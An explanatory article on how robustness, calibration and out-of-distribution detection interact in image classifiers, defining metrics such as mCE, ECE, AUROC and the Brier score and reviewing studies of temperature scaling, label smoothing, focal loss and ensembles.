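# Trade-offs between robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection in machine learning

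## The reliability axes and what counts as a trade-off

A classifier is a machine-learning system that sorts inputs into categories. Developers usually judge it by test accuracy, the share of right answers on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A classifier with high test accuracy can still lose accuracy on blurry photographs, attach 99% confidence to answers that are often wrong, or confidently label an object that belongs to none of its categories. Researchers use a separate test for each of these failures. A reliability axis is a property that such a test measures, other than ordinary test accuracy.

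Methods designed to improve one axis tend to affect the others too, sometimes for the worse. Researchers began to check for this systematically around 2019 and 2020. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured several axes for each of a set of regularization methods (training techniques that keep a network from fitting its training set too closely) and found mixed effects. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) asked whether a single method could improve every axis at once. Both studies, like much of the later work, used image classifiers, so the definitions start with those.

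### From an image to a confidence

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and puts out one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Most studies use that probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the classifier's confidence. Suppose a network that knows cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.67. If the cat logit rises to 3, the probability increases to 0.84. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of the very high confidences of neural networks to how steeply the exponential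 grows.

Doubling all three logits, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.87. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so a change in training can shift every confidence without changing accuracy. The probabilities also sum to one over the known classes, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

Most of the experiments use one of a few training sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small colour images in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

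### Accuracy on altered inputs

The word "robustness" has no settled meaning. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed 380 papers and called the notion ill-defined. They split it into robustness against natural alterations and robustness against an attacker, which need different tests.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs altered by noise, blur, weather effects or compression that leave the correct label unchanged. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. These include low-light sensor noise, motion blur, frost on the lens, fog and JPEG artifacts. Each type has five severities, making 75 corruptions in all, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich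 discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles distortions it has not seen before.

The simplest score is the average error rate over all 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer the mean corruption error (mCE), because some corruptions are harder than others: fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. For each corruption type $c$ they add up the network's errors $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a yardstick:

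$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

An mCE of 100% therefore means that a model is as bad as AlexNet, and values above 100% are possible. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the mCE, which is good practice because the label "mCE" can refer to either. Chun and colleagues, for example, use it for plain averages on CIFAR-100 and for the AlexNet version on ImageNet.

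A further choice, which matters more for trade-offs, is whether the score rewards accuracy on corrupted images or a small drop from clean to corrupted ones. Suppose one network scores 90% on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones, while another scores 75% and 63%. The first is more accurate on corrupted images, but the second keeps a larger fraction of its clean accuracy (84% against 80%). *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) divides accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's "relative mCE" subtracts the clean error from the error on corrupted images. On such scores, a method that lowers clean accuracy can appear to improve robustness.

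Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs altered, within a small budget, by an attacker who is trying to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two kinds of robustness apart as an average case and a worst case. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, a random corruption $c$ and an added distortion $\delta$ of size below $b$, they write:

$$\text{corruption: } \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad \text{adversarial: } \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

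In practice the attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for each image. The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of a distortion. As Tocchetti and colleagues explain, the $L_0$ distance counts how many values changed, $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

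A gradient attack finds a harmful distortion by computing how the network's loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce) changes with each pixel, then nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the image back within the allowed distortion limit after each one. Chun and colleagues use FGSM with a limit of 8/255, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 2/255, so the two papers' error rates are not directly comparable.

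Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find distortions that this one missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences. Certified robustness is a stricter standard because it guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every input within a given range.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

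Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, with prediction $\hat{Y}$, true label $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

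No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 to check this, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses $M$ bins of equal width. Within each bin $B_m$ it compares the accuracy with the average confidence, and it weights the gap by the share of the $n$ predictions that fall in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

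Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions land in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 510 of them (85%) are right. The other 400 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 268 (67%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%. The root-mean-square version in *PixMix* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root afterwards, which gives large gaps more weight. Here it gives 7.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also adapt the bin edges to the data. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Its abbreviation differs from that of the corruption score, mCE, only in the capital M.

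ECE depends on the number of bins and on where their edges lie, and binning tends to underestimate the true error, as *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out. One cause is that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a classifier is useful. With ten equally common classes, a network that always answers "cat" with 10% confidence is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

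Calibration also depends on the test set. A network's confidence may match its accuracy on clean photographs but not on foggy ones, so a claim about calibration has to specify the test images. *PixMix* reports calibration on both kinds of photograph.

### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data. It may look different but still belong to a known class, which is called covariate shift, or it may belong to a class the model was never taught, which is called semantic shift. For example, suppose a food classifier is trained only on photographs of plates in bright daylight. A yellow, grainy photograph of a bowl of noodle soup in a dim restaurant is a case of covariate shift. A selfie, an example used in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), is a case of semantic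 shift.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ that leaves the rule from inputs to labels $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ fixed. Yang and colleagues hold that new classes bring new inputs, so $P(X)$ changes too. The selfie example fits their view, since the food photographs include nothing like it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the plain-language definition, the appearance of classes not seen in training, which is sufficient here.

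The classifier should still label the dim soup photo "noodle soup", but it should decline to label the selfie. Keeping accuracy under covariate shift, as with the soup, is called OOD generalization, and corruption robustness is one form of it. Flagging inputs from outside the training distribution, such as the selfie, is called OOD detection, or anomaly detection in some papers. These inputs usually belong to unknown classes.

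Wang and colleagues note a tension between being robust to covariate shift and being able to detect it. If designers want a low confidence score on dim photographs so that the system can flag them, and a high score on the same photographs because the label is right, no single score can meet both requirements. The conflict is in the specification, so better training will not remove it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) resolves it by counting altered images of known classes as in-distribution, which seems the sensible choice for most classifiers. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the system to reject anything unlike its training data.

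Many standard tests mix semantic shift, meaning new classes, with a change in image style. For example, when a network trained on ImageNet has to reject pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, both the classes and the style are new. Wang and colleagues isolate semantic shift by using carefully chosen classes from a larger edition of ImageNet that are absent from the 1,000-class version.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and accepts those above a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline. Accuracy would be a poor measure of such a detector, because if 99% of inputs are in-distribution, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate.

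AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. If three familiar images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.80 and 0.50, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

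FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts. If it accepts 300 of 1,000 selfies, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. A detector can have a decent AUROC and a bad FPR95 when a minority of unfamiliar images score very high. Chun and colleagues report a different metric, the detection error at each method's best threshold.

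AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while ECE depends on their values. Squeezing all confidences towards the middle while preserving their order therefore changes ECE but not AUROC.

A classifier's OOD detection result depends on the scoring rule and the set of unfamiliar images chosen for the test. Hesse and colleagues left OOD detection out of their comparison of 326 models because the result depends on the detection method. Results vary just as much with the image set. *PixMix* averages over seven sets, from random noise and surface textures to house numbers and indoor scenes, and a method can do well on the noise and badly on the scenes.

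### What "trade-off" can mean

Papers use the word for at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most practical trade-off claim is that applying a certain method raises one axis and lowers another. Testing it calls for comparing models with and without the method, using the same architecture, training data and training length, and ideally several training runs to reduce the influence of chance. Chun and colleagues use one network design for their CIFAR-100 tests and vary the regularization method. Hesse and colleagues, who work with models published by others, compare only networks available both with and without the method. Such evidence supports a claim only about that method at that strength, because a different method might raise the first axis without lowering the second.

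A negative correlation between two axes means that, across many models, those that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Hesse and colleagues rank a large and varied pool of 326 models on each axis and compute how far the rankings agree (Spearman's rank correlation). The results depend heavily on which models are in the pool, and Hesse and colleagues note that earlier studies, with fewer and older models, can reach contradictory findings. Correlations also don't identify causes, because models differ in size, data and age all at once, and any of these can make scores on two axes rise together or move in opposite directions.

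An impossibility claim is the strongest kind because it covers models that nobody has built. It needs a proof and an argument that the proof's assumptions fit real data. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a theorem that, for some simple datasets, no classifier that makes any errors can resist every adversarial distortion of a size on the order of $d^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Quadrupling the number of values halves that size. The theorem applies only to those datasets, and whether photographs of dogs behave like them is an empirical question.

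Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. Even if a method raised corruption accuracy by 5 points and lowered AUROC by 4 points every time it was applied, that effect would not determine the correlation between the two metrics.

| Network | Corruption accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 70% |
| Small, with the method | 65% | 66% |
| Large | 80% | 90% |
| Large, with the method | 85% | 86% |

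Each matched pair shows a trade-off, but the two axes are strongly positively correlated across the four networks, because increasing network size raises both by far more than the method changes either. A survey of published models would also show a positive correlation, and a developer who relied on it to choose the method would end up with a lower AUROC.

Conversely, a negative correlation between two axes across models does not establish a trade-off. Suppose that newer networks in some pool have better corruption accuracy and, because their developers train them longer, worse calibration. A new augmentation method could still improve both axes in any one of those networks. Guo and colleagues decline to claim that the links they report between network design and calibration are causal.

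Neither sort of measurement can establish that a trade-off is unavoidable. Even if a hundred methods each damage some axis, another method might not, and one model that does well on both axes refutes the claim for its setting. A theorem also doesn't determine what happens to actual models. If it were proven that corruption accuracy and AUROC can never add up to more than 180 points, a network at 60 and 70 would still be 50 points below that limit, and its developers might improve both for years before the limit forced them to trade one for the other.

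### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

To compare whole models on several axes, researchers borrow two terms from economics. Model A dominates model B if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models, or settings of a method, that no other one in the comparison dominates. Three invented models are enough to show both:

| Model | Corruption accuracy | AUROC |
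|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% |
| B | 78% | 80% |
| C | 68% | 79% |

A and B each score better than C on both axes, so both dominate C, and these two axes give no reason to choose it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has the higher corruption accuracy and A has the higher AUROC. The frontier therefore consists of A and B, and the choice between them depends on what the user needs.

Switching from A to B means giving up 5 points of AUROC, which is a trade-off among the models in the table. But the frontier depends on which models are compared. A fourth model with 80% and 88% would dominate all the others, and the frontier would shrink to a single point.

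A Pareto improvement is a change after which the new model dominates the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a method can achieve this over its own baseline, the same network with ordinary training. The new model need not beat rival methods on any axis, such as calibration or OOD detection. Because doing worse on a single axis rules out dominance, a method can be a Pareto improvement in a paper that measures two axes and cease to be one when somebody measures a third.

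## Changing a model's confidence: calibration against the ability to rank errors and outliers

ECE depends on the level of a model's confidences and AUROC only on their order, so ECE does not show whether a training method that changes the level has preserved, improved or worsened the order. Detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs depends on that order.

A classifier that is right on 80% of its test images and gives every one a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes, because right and wrong answers always tie. A tie counts as half a win in AUROC, so its AUROC is 50%. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, give an example of the reverse, in which each prediction's confidence is the true probability that it is right, raised to the power of 1,000. The order is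 still the best possible, but a prediction that is right 99.9% of the time has a confidence of 0.37.

Recalibration can produce something close to the constant classifier. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tumour classifier whose developers give every "malignant" prediction a confidence of 0.7 and every "benign" one 0.8, because that is how often each prediction was correct on a validation set. These confidences are calibrated, but a doctor can no longer use them to tell a clear malignant case from a doubtful one.

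Ranking a model's mistakes below its correct answers is called failure prediction or selective classification. In failure prediction, researchers usually report the AUROC, with correct answers as the positive cases and wrong answers as the negative ones. In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other inputs to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 of the 600 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 2%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it also improves when the classifier simply makes fewer mistakes.

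### The two parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group the $n$ predictions by confidence, so that $n_m$ of them share the confidence $p_m$ and a fraction $a_m$ of those are right. The score then splits exactly into two sums:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(p_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,a_m(1-a_m)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

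The calibration term resembles ECE, with squared gaps. The refinement term does not contain $p_m$ at all. It depends only on how well the grouping separates right answers from wrong ones, and it reaches zero when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. (Some authors, including Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, use "refinement" for the separation itself, so that more of it is better.)

The constant classifier has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose a second classifier is also 80% accurate. Half its predictions have a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of those are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.85, and 70% of those are right. Its calibration term is 0.0125 and its refinement term is 0.15, so its Brier score is 0.1625, slightly worse than the constant classifier's 0.16. But its AUROC is 66%, compared with 50% for the constant classifier. Replacing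 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.85 with 0.70 removes the calibration term and lowers the Brier score to 0.15 without changing how the predictions are ranked.

Some earlier work treated this split as a trade-off, because when two terms have a fixed sum, one can fall only if the other rises. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues point out that the conflict arises only if the total error stays constant. The formula does not require this. In the example, the calibration term falls to zero while the refinement term stays at 0.15, so the total error falls.

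### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to change the level is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Developers fit the temperature $T$ on held-out images. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises them all. The largest logit remains the largest, so accuracy cannot change.

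Whether the ranking can change depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the lead of the larger logit over the smaller. An image with a bigger lead gets a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of the images is fixed. With three or more classes, each rival adds a term of its own:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \max} \exp\!\big(-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T\big)}$$

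Two images can then swap places:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.452 |
| (1.2, 0, −20) | 0.769 | 0.573 |

In the first image, the top class's logit is 2 higher than those of the other two classes, which are equal. In the second, it is only 1.2 higher than the runner-up's, and the third class's logit is so low that it barely affects the confidence. At a low temperature, the gap between the top class and the runner-up determines which image ranks as more confident, while at a higher one the number of classes with logits near the top matters more. The ranking of these two images reverses at a temperature of about 1.15.

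Temperature scaling could therefore help or harm detection, but its effect on ranking errors appears to be small. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fitted the temperature on a validation set and found that this made failure prediction slightly worse. Even when they chose the best temperature for failure prediction on the test set itself, an advantage no developer would have, the improvement was negligible. A single temperature can correct a model's average confidence, and researchers comparing training methods can apply this correction to every model first, but it adds almost no information about which answers are wrong.

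### Lowering confidence during training

Label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence during training, so they can also change what the network learns. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This loss keeps falling as the confidence approaches 1, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits long after the network classifies an image correctly.

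Label smoothing replaces the target with a mixture of the label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for a cat photo is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.91, so training lowers any confidence above that.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability $p$ of the labelled class grows, giving $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is a quarter of its usual value at $p = 0.5$ and a hundredth at $p = 0.9$. The minimum is still at $p = 1$, but images the network already classifies well contribute so little that training rarely makes it extremely confident about them.

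Label smoothing and focal loss can both improve calibration considerably. Chun and colleagues found that label smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a CIFAR-100 network from 8.0% to 2.5%. Zhu and colleagues report that focal loss reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-110 (a standard image network with 110 layers) on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 1.6%.

Ordinary training tends to leave networks overconfident, so lowering all confidences brings their average closer to the accuracy, but it also lowers confidence in the right answers. Zhu and colleagues argue that the best ECE requires the correct proportion of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, whereas failure prediction works best when confidence separates the two completely. If an obvious cat and a borderline one both end up near 0.91, we can no longer tell from the confidence which prediction is safer. In their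 experiments, label smoothing improved the overall ECE but worsened it on correctly classified images, where the model had become underconfident.

### The effect on failure prediction

To measure the damage, Zhu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same schedule of 200 epochs (passes through the training data), changing only the calibration method. They repeated each run three times and used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence. The failure-prediction AUROC on CIFAR-10 was:

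| Network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.76% | 81.89% | 90.70% |
| WideResNet | 93.24% | 85.30% | 91.86% |
| DenseNet | 92.87% | 84.45% | 92.31% |
| ConvMixer | 92.02% | 86.01% | 91.32% |

Label smoothing lowers scores by 6 to 9 points, far more than the variation between runs. Focal loss lowers them by less than 1.5 points, and for ResNet-110 the difference is well within the noise. The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowers scores by only 1 to 2 points for the first three networks, and focal loss by less than 1. The paper's claim that popular calibration methods harm failure prediction is fair about the direction of the effect, but the size varies too much to treat these methods as one category when making a practical decision.

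In the same experiments, with a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the ResNet-110 also accepts 45.0% of its mistakes after ordinary training and 44.8% after label smoothing. Since these rates are almost the same, the 9-point fall in AUROC must come from extra confusion between right and wrong answers among the most confident predictions. This would greatly harm a system that acts only on its most confident answers, but would barely affect one that accepts nearly every answer.

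Xia and colleagues found that pattern on larger tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They varied only $\alpha$ between runs and left out augmentations that alter the labels. Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the ImageNet networks had to classify every image, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than networks trained without it. To reach a risk of 1% on ImageNet, they had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, both versions of the third network labeled part of a sidewalk as road, but only the label-smoothed version did so with very high confidence.

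### Why label smoothing disturbs the order

According to Xia and colleagues, label smoothing harms the ranking of images because of those that the network fits badly. A network that fit the smoothed targets perfectly would output $(1-\alpha)\bar\pi_k + \alpha/K$, where $\bar\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, and would therefore rank all images just as $\bar\pi_k$ does.

Their argument compares the gradients of the two losses, which determine how a training step moves each logit. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $\pi_k - \bar\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the network's own probability. For label smoothing it is $\pi_k - (1-\alpha)\bar\pi_k - \alpha/K$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra downward push that label smoothing adds:

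$$\alpha\,\bar\pi_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The term $\alpha/K$ shifts all logits equally, so it does not affect the softmax. For the predicted class, $\bar\pi_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The push on the top logit is therefore strongest when the network is most likely to be right.

A network might give two images the same confidence of 0.9, even though its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for one and a 40% chance for the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the downward push on the top logit is 0.095 for the reliable prediction and 0.040 for the doubtful one. Over training, this lowers the top logit of reliable predictions more than that of doubtful ones, and can move the doubtful ones up the ranking.

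The argument predicts that the harm should grow on images the network fits poorly. To check, Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and let each ResNet-50 answer only the 10% of images on which it was most confident. The errors among those accepted images were:

| Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 of 7,940 (1.2%) | 74 of 1,148 (6.4%) |
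| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 174 of 7,422 (2.3%) | 296 of 1,666 (17.8%) |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 258 of 6,726 (3.8%) | 647 of 2,362 (27.4%) |

Total errors rise from 168 to 470 and then to 905, and most of the increase comes from the sketches. The vision transformer shows the same pattern more weakly, with 125, 260 and 548 errors. The sketches are a case of covariate shift, so label smoothing makes confidence least trustworthy on unusual-looking inputs, where a rejection rule is most useful.

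In a second check, among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the label-smoothed ResNet-50 has larger top logits on its wrong answers than on its right ones, while ordinary training produces no such gap. Together these results make the explanation convincing for image classifiers, but the effect was weaker on two small tabular datasets, perhaps because simple data leave few badly fitted examples.

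### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

The evidence on label smoothing for OOD detection is mixed. Chun and colleagues averaged the detection error over seven sets of unfamiliar images. Label smoothing lowered the error slightly for their baseline, from 18.1% to 17.6%, and much more for a network trained with Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image (28.7% to 17.9%). With ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, it raised the error from 19.8% to 25.6%. The paper gives a single value for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report that label smoothing hurt a CIFAR-10 network's ability to reject photographs of house numbers, with the AUROC falling from 95.9% to 92.6%.

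A score tuned to find unfamiliar inputs can also do worse at finding mistakes, and vice versa, because the two tasks can require opposite decisions about the same input. A photograph of a dog that the network labels "cat" belongs to a known class, so an OOD detector should accept it, while a failure predictor should reject it. In a follow-up by Zhu's group, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), many popular OOD detection methods made failure prediction worse because they left the network underconfident on correctly classified images of known classes. Xia and colleagues likewise found that scores designed for OOD detection perform poorly in selective classification.

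A low ECE also does not identify networks that detect outliers well. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 networks from a public collection built for architecture research. In one part of the collection, ECE correlated strongly with accuracy under attack and under corruption among the 1,000 most accurate CIFAR-10 networks. The correlation between ECE and the area under the curve on two shifted datasets (noisy CIFAR-10 images and house numbers) disappeared when the study included networks with a wider range of accuracy. These results compare architectures, so they do not predict the effect of a given calibration method.

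### Repairs that improve the order

For a network already trained with label smoothing, Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalization, a method from earlier work. It leaves the predictions alone and replaces the softmax confidence with the largest logit divided by the size of the whole logit vector:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

Developers choose the exponent $p$ on a validation set. The logits (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) give identical softmax probabilities, but with $p = 2$ their scores are 0.90 and 0.76. For the same softmax probabilities, the score is lower when the top logit is larger, and after label smoothing a larger top logit is a sign of error. In the experiments, normalization brought label-smoothed networks close to those with ordinary training. The ordinarily trained networks gained almost nothing because their top logits don't indicate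 errors in this way. The normalized score is no longer a probability, but a system can still report the softmax confidence to its users and use the normalized score to decide what to reject.

Zhu and colleagues instead change the training to look for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely raise the loss. They reason that if a right answer survives such changes, the network probably gives it a large margin over the other classes, and that mistakes should have smaller margins. Their method combines the existing techniques of averaging the weights from several points in training and minimizing the loss at the worst nearby weight setting.

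For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the failure-prediction AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and cut the ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 85.0% to 87.2% and the ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 79.5% to 84.7%. The method also reduced the drop in AUROC seen late in ordinary training, while test accuracy is still rising. Stopping early would preserve the AUROC but lower accuracy. The link between flatness and margins remains a hypothesis, but the measurements show that better calibration need not worsen the ranking of errors, at least on these datasets.

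RefCal, the method of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, tries to get both by separating the work into two stages. The first trains the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation. The second freezes that part and trains only a final linear layer, with a calibration loss. For the first stage they define a refinement loss over the representations $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \sum_i \Big( \min_{p} \tfrac12\|z_i - z_p\|^2 - \min_{n} \tfrac12\|z_i - z_n\|^2 \Big)$$

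Here $p$ runs over images of the same class as image $i$, and $n$ over images of other classes. The loss is low when each image lies near another image of its own class and far from all images of other classes. In practice they minimize the existing supervised contrastive loss, which they prove is always larger than $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$. This lowers an upper bound on the refinement loss, but may not lower the refinement loss by the same amount.

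Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, RefCal raised accuracy from 47.6% to 58.5% on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 94.0% to 96.2% and reduced the ECE from 21.7% to 13.8%. It also improved all three measures on regular CIFAR-100 with label smoothing. In the OOD test with house numbers, it reduced the FPR95 of the cross-entropy network from 30.5% to 16.3%. But the gains depend on the calibration method in the second stage. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 5.5% to 27.0%.

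There are also reasons to doubt that these figures show better ranking of errors. The paper first defines its AUC over right and wrong answers, but later describes it as measuring separability between the classes. The values on CIFAR-100 are around 98%, whereas Zhu and colleagues obtained about 85% for failure prediction on the same dataset, so the reported AUC probably measures how well the network tells classes apart. That would improve with accuracy anyway. The baselines are also questionable, because temperature scaling appears to lower accuracy from 47.6% to 45.4% in the results for unequal class sizes. Dividing logits by a constant cannot lower accuracy, so those two rows must come from different networks. RefCal may well improve the ranking of errors, but the flat-minima experiments are better evidence that a method can improve ranking and calibration together.

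### Ensembles and augmentations that soften labels

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. Its confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree on the top class. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a choice between cat and dog. Their confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 (the last for "dog"), which average 0.73, but the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is 0.6. Ensembles usually raise accuracy as well, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks when the members are overconfident. If the members are well calibrated or underconfident, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

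Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, tested this by adding Mixup to three kinds of ensemble. The first was four separately trained networks, the second had four members that share most of their weights, and the third was one network run with 20 different random sets of units switched off. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs, Mixup made all three more accurate but worsened their ECE. A breakdown by confidence level showed that single networks trained with Mixup were already underconfident on the test images and that their ensembles were more so, which explains the worse ECE. Label smoothing had a similar effect on ensembles, especially at $\alpha$ of 0.2 and above.

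The same double correction can occur within one network. When Chun and colleagues added label smoothing to a network trained with Mixup, its ECE rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, although label smoothing had improved the baseline. Using both techniques can overcorrect for overconfidence, even if each works well alone.

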